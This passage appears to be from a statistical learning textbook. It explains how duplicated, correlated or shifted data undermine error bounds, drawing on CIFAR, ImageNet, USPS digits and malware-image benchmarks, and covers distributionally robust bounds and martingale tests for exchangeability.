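The hold-out bound uses the assumption of independent draws from one source in two ways. A classifier with true error ε gets all n test examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n. Multiplying the n probabilities requires the examples to be independent, and using the same ε for the test set and future mail requires both to come from one distribution. Bounds computed from training data need the same conditions. The union bound adds up terms of this form, the ghost-sample argument swaps real and ghost examples at random, and the compression argument uses the examples outside the kept subset as an independent test set.

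Suppose someone pastes the 7,291 training digits into a file twice. For a weighted-sum rule with 8-bit weights that classifies every digit correctly, the union bound's limit on the error rate falls from about 20% to about 10%, although the second copy adds no information.

### Test images that also appear in training

Copies do the most harm when one is in the training set and another is in the test set, because a network can then classify the test image correctly from memory. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by having a program find the most similar training image for each test image and a person compare the two. About 3.3% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100 had a copy or near-copy, mostly in the training set. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 network had an error rate of 0% on test images with a copy in training,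 compared with 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, found far more copies in image collections used to train networks to recognise types of malware. Each image shows a program's bytes as shades of grey. In the official split of one collection, MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images had an identical or near-identical copy in the training set. In another, MalNet-Tiny, 14.9% of the test images matched a training image pixel for pixel, even though its makers had removed repeated files, because different files can produce the same image.

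Both teams then remeasured the error without the copies. Barz and Denzler replaced the copied test images with new ones from the same source. Larson and Leach kept one image from each group of near-copies, split the data again and retrained. The table gives their results for ResNets and the hold-out limit that someone unaware of the copies would have calculated at 95% confidence.

| Data set | Error with copies | Hold-out limit | Error without copies |
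|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.1% | 26.8% | 29.2% |
| MaleVis | 3.6% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 21.3% | 21.8% | 29.7% |

In every row, the error without copies is above the limit. Removing copies also changed the mix of malware families, which could explain part of the rise in the last two rows. But Larson and Leach tested the same trained network on images with and without a copy in the training data, adjusting for the mix of families. In both collections, accuracy was about 20 points lower on the images without a copy, though the MaleVis estimate is imprecise.

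Copies can also raise the measured error. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found that 1.58% of ImageNet's validation images also appear in its training set, nearly always with a different label. A ResNet-50 classified only 30% of these images correctly, compared with 80% overall, apparently because it had memorised the training label.

Different datasets can also overlap. According to *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), the training set of one benchmark for programs that score image captions contains 68.4% of another benchmark's test samples.

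IID data can contain repeated examples. In Buntine's steel plant, the same 64 products would recur in the test set and in later production. In the image collections, many copies came from how people gathered the data, so new images may match the training set much less often.

### How many independent examples a test set is worth

A training set with near-copies contains less evidence than its size suggests. Larson and Leach trained networks on one image per group of near-copies, and then on all the images in each group. Including the copies made the training sets 1.2 to 2.3 times as large but changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on each of the five collections they tested.

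Examples can also be related without being copies. According to *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics* (2020), the USPS digits come from ZIP codes on mail at the main post office in Buffalo, New York, and very little is known about the writers. A ZIP code has at least five digits, usually in one person's handwriting. If a classifier misreads one of them, it is probably more likely to misread the others.

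Suppose the test digits come in clusters of b, one cluster per writer, and let r be the correlation between the reader's mistakes on two digits from the same cluster. With a true error of p, the number of mistakes in a cluster has variance

b · p(1 − p) · (1 + (b − 1)r).

For independent digits the last factor would be 1. A test set of n digits is therefore worth roughly as much as

n / (1 + (b − 1)r)

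independent ones, a number called the *effective sample size*. The table applies this to the support vector machine that misread 4.04% of the 2,007 test digits. The clusters are invented. A correlation of 0.2 means that after one misread digit, the chance of misreading another by the same writer is 23% instead of 4%.

| Structure of the test set | Effective sample size | Error limit at 95% confidence |
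|---|---|---|
| Independent digits | 2,007 | 4.8% |
| Five digits per writer, r = 0.2 | 1,115 | 5.1% |
| Five digits per writer, r = 1 | 401 | 6.0% |
| 100 digits per writer, r = 0.2 | 96 | 9.3% |

Having many digits from the same writer does not bias the measured error of 4.04%, but it makes that estimate less reliable. If 20 people had written 100 digits each, someone who assumed independence would report an upper limit of 4.8% on the true error, when the data supported a limit of about 9.3%.

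If the same people wrote both the training and test digits, the measured error describes performance on familiar handwriting. The makers of MNIST avoided this by using different writers for the two sets, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025).

### Tokens of text

Text is an extreme case of dependence, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the correlation between a model's losses on two tokens k steps apart is c^k, then n tokens estimate the average loss about as precisely as n(1 − c)/(1 + c) independent tokens would. With c = 0.9, that is n/19 independent tokens.

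*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoids the problem by counting a whole document as one example. The drawback is that a collection of 10,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each provides 10,000 examples instead of 10 million. Single tokens drawn at random from the collection would be independent, but a bound based on them limits only the average loss on the collection, not on new text.

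*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) uses a different argument to count every token as a data point. It goes through the text in order and subtracts the expected loss, given the text so far, from the model's actual loss on each token. The difference averages zero whatever came before, so the running total is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales and does not require independence. With 10 million tokens instead of 10,000 documents, the penalty for a given description length shrinks by a factor of about 32.

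In exchange, the guarantee covers only contexts that occurred in training, with the next token drawn afresh. The paper defends this restriction by arguing that many different tokens can follow most contexts, for example at the start of a sentence. A model that had only memorised the continuations in the training data would do badly on fresh ones, so a non-vacuous bound still requires some generalization.

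### A second test set for ImageNet

An error bound computed from a clean test set of independent examples may not hold if future data come from a different distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to measure how much a small difference matters. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions.

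Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on new ImageNet images than on the original ones, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier had an error of 17.1% on the original images, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 17.5%, and an error of 27.8% on the new images.

Chance can explain at most about one point of the difference on a test set of this size. There is also little sign that the drop came from researchers tuning their classifiers on the old test images for years. That would have made the newest classifiers gain less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Near-copies of test images in the training set explain little as well. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) found them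 for 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, using a broader definition than Barz and Denzler's, and calculated that they account for at most one point of the drop.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) describes a later analysis that traced much of the drop in accuracy to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of the two sets, and left about 3.6 points unexplained. The paper attributes part of the drop to images with several valid labels.

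Newer models still show the gap. Guo reports a mean accuracy of 72% for 36 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 79% on the original images, though the two averages may not cover the same models.

Malware developers change their programs deliberately, and the drop in accuracy can be larger. Larson and Leach trained a network on malware that had appeared by January 2020 and tested it on programs from the following 16 months. Its accuracy was 20.6%, versus 45.4% on random splits with the same number of examples per family. Part of this difference comes from copies, which were common in the random splits and rare in the split by date.

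### The USPS training and test digits

The 2,007 USPS test digits differ systematically from the 7,291 training digits. Conformal prediction makes the difference easy to measure because its guarantee holds for any classifier when the examples are exchangeable, and a change of distribution breaks exchangeability.

A nearest-neighbour conformal predictor met its target error rate on the shuffled digits. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) also ran the predictor on the digits in their original order, at 95% confidence, and its error rate was 5% on the training digits and 8% on the test digits. The 169 errors on the test digits were seven standard deviations above the expected number of about 100. In 142 of the 169 cases the prediction set was empty, which at least marked the digit as unlike the others.

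This affects the comparisons in earlier sections. The compression bound on the support vector machine, for example, applies to mail that resembles the training digits, while the measured error of 4.04% comes from the test digits. The hold-out limit of 4.8% is valid whatever the training digits are like, as long as future mail resembles the test digits, but nobody can check that from the collection.

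The NIST data used to build MNIST had training digits written by Census employees and test digits written by high school students, whose digits were much harder to read. MNIST's training and test sets each contain equal numbers of digits from the two groups. This makes the sets comparable, but a test on the mixture doesn't measure how well a classifier trained only on employees' digits would read students' digits.

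### Bounds that allow for a change

In 2010, Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues proved the best-known bound for a classifier trained on one distribution and used on another. For every classifier h in a class H,

error of h on new data ≤ error of h on old data + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new data. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in H can reach.

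To see why this holds, let h* be the classifier with that lowest total. The error of h on the new data is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on the old data. They can disagree on an example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the old data is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these terms gives the bound.

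Unlabelled images are enough to estimate D, but the estimate needs its own allowance for selection because D is a maximum over pairs of classifiers. For the weighted-sum rules and 2,007 images, that allowance is on the order of √(257/2,007), or 36 percentage points, before constants and logarithms.

One cannot estimate λ without labels from the new distribution. Suppose a shape that makes up 10% of the mail always means 7 in the old mail and always means 1 in the new. The images have the same distribution in both, so D is zero, but a classifier that was perfect on the old mail misreads 10% of the new. Every classifier gets the shape wrong in one of the two, so λ is at least 10%, but one cannot tell this from the unlabelled images. Users often assume that λ is small, and if it isn't, the error bound they compute can be too low.

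*Distributionally robust* learning bounds the error on every distribution within a fixed distance ρ of the training distribution. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) works out how much data this takes for a family of distances. The simplest is half the average of (L − 1)² over the training distribution, where L is the ratio of an example's new probability to its old one. For example, doubling the share of barred 7s from 2% of the mail to 4% gives a distance of about 0.01.

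The worst new distribution gives every misread image more weight, by the same factor, and takes that weight from the others. Raising the error from p to q this way uses up a distance of (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). A classifier with true error p therefore has a worst-case error of

p + √( 2ρ · p(1 − p) ),

or 100% once p reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ). This formula increases with p, so minimising the ordinary training error also minimises the worst-case training error, and a limit on the true error becomes a limit on the worst case. With ρ = 0.1, the hold-out limit of 4.8% for the digits becomes 14.4%.

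For a class of VC dimension v that contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed for a worst-case error of at most ε grows in proportion to

(1/ε) · (1 + ρ/ε) · (v + ln(1/δ)).

If no classifier in the class is perfect, the learner can only aim to be within ε of the lowest worst-case error in the class. The number of examples needed then grows as (1 + ρ)/ε² · (v + ln(1/δ)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table uses these formulas for one weighted-sum rule with ε = 5% and δ = 1%. The theorems do not specify their constants, so the table sets them to 1, and only the growth down each column is meaningful.

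| Distance ρ | Worst-case error if the true error is 4.04% | Examples, perfect rule in the class | Examples, no such assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 5,200 | 105,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.8% | 6,300 | 106,000 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 15,700 | 115,000 |
| 1 | 31.9% | 110,000 | 209,000 |

When a perfect rule exists, the number of examples needed for robustness rises quickly, because the worst-case error formula is steepest near zero. With ρ = 1, a worst-case error of 5% requires a true error of about 0.12%. Without a perfect rule, ordinary learning already needs so many examples that going from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 only doubles the number.

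The user has to choose ρ, but cannot estimate from the old distribution's data how far away the new one will be. For the best ImageNet classifier, the rise in error from 17.1% to 27.8% corresponds to a ρ of at least 0.04, but calculating this requires labels for the new images. The guarantee also covers only changes in how common different examples are. An example with zero probability in training keeps zero probability in every distribution considered, so the theorem does not cover a new way of writing a digit that had zero probability in training.

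The required accuracy also depends on how the shift is measured. A shift that is small in KL divergence, which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, can make rare mistakes far more common. With ρ = 0.1, keeping the worst-case error at 1% requires a true error of about one in 6 million under the KL divergence, compared with one in 2,200 under the distance in the table. How much data robust learning needs under the KL divergence is an open question.

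### Betting against exchangeability

No bound can protect against every change, so it is useful to detect changes early, and conformal p-values can be used to do this. If the examples are exchangeable and the program breaks ties at random, the p-values of the correct labels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on these p-values at fair odds will then not make money on average.

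One simple bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.5/√p when an example's p-value is p. A strange example with a p-value of 1% multiplies it by 5, and a very ordinary one with a p-value of 100% halves it. If the examples are exchangeable and the gambler starts with a capital of 1, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C, by *Ville's inequality*. So if it reaches 100, either the examples are not exchangeable or an event with at most a 1% chance has happened.

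Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, applied such a test to the USPS digits. The gambler's final capital was 2 × 10^10 with the digits in their original order and about 0.01 after a random shuffle.

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) separates two possible causes, a change in the mix of digits and a change in how people write the same digit. A test sensitive only to the mix ended with a value above 10^18. A test that compared each digit only with others of the same label reached about 10^10, and started rising over the last 2,007 digits. The training and test digits therefore seem to differ both in their mix and in their appearance.

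A test like this can help decide when to retrain a classifier. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, trained a program to predict quality scores for white wines and then gave it red ones. Its average error rose from 0.49 to 0.81 points. Two versions of the test, set to raise an alarm when the capital reached 100, detected the change after a median of 83 and 86 red wines. The procedure ran three bets side by side, one for each third of the training data, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 3%.

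The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because each bet detects only some kinds of change. These tests also need correct labels for at least a sample of the new examples.
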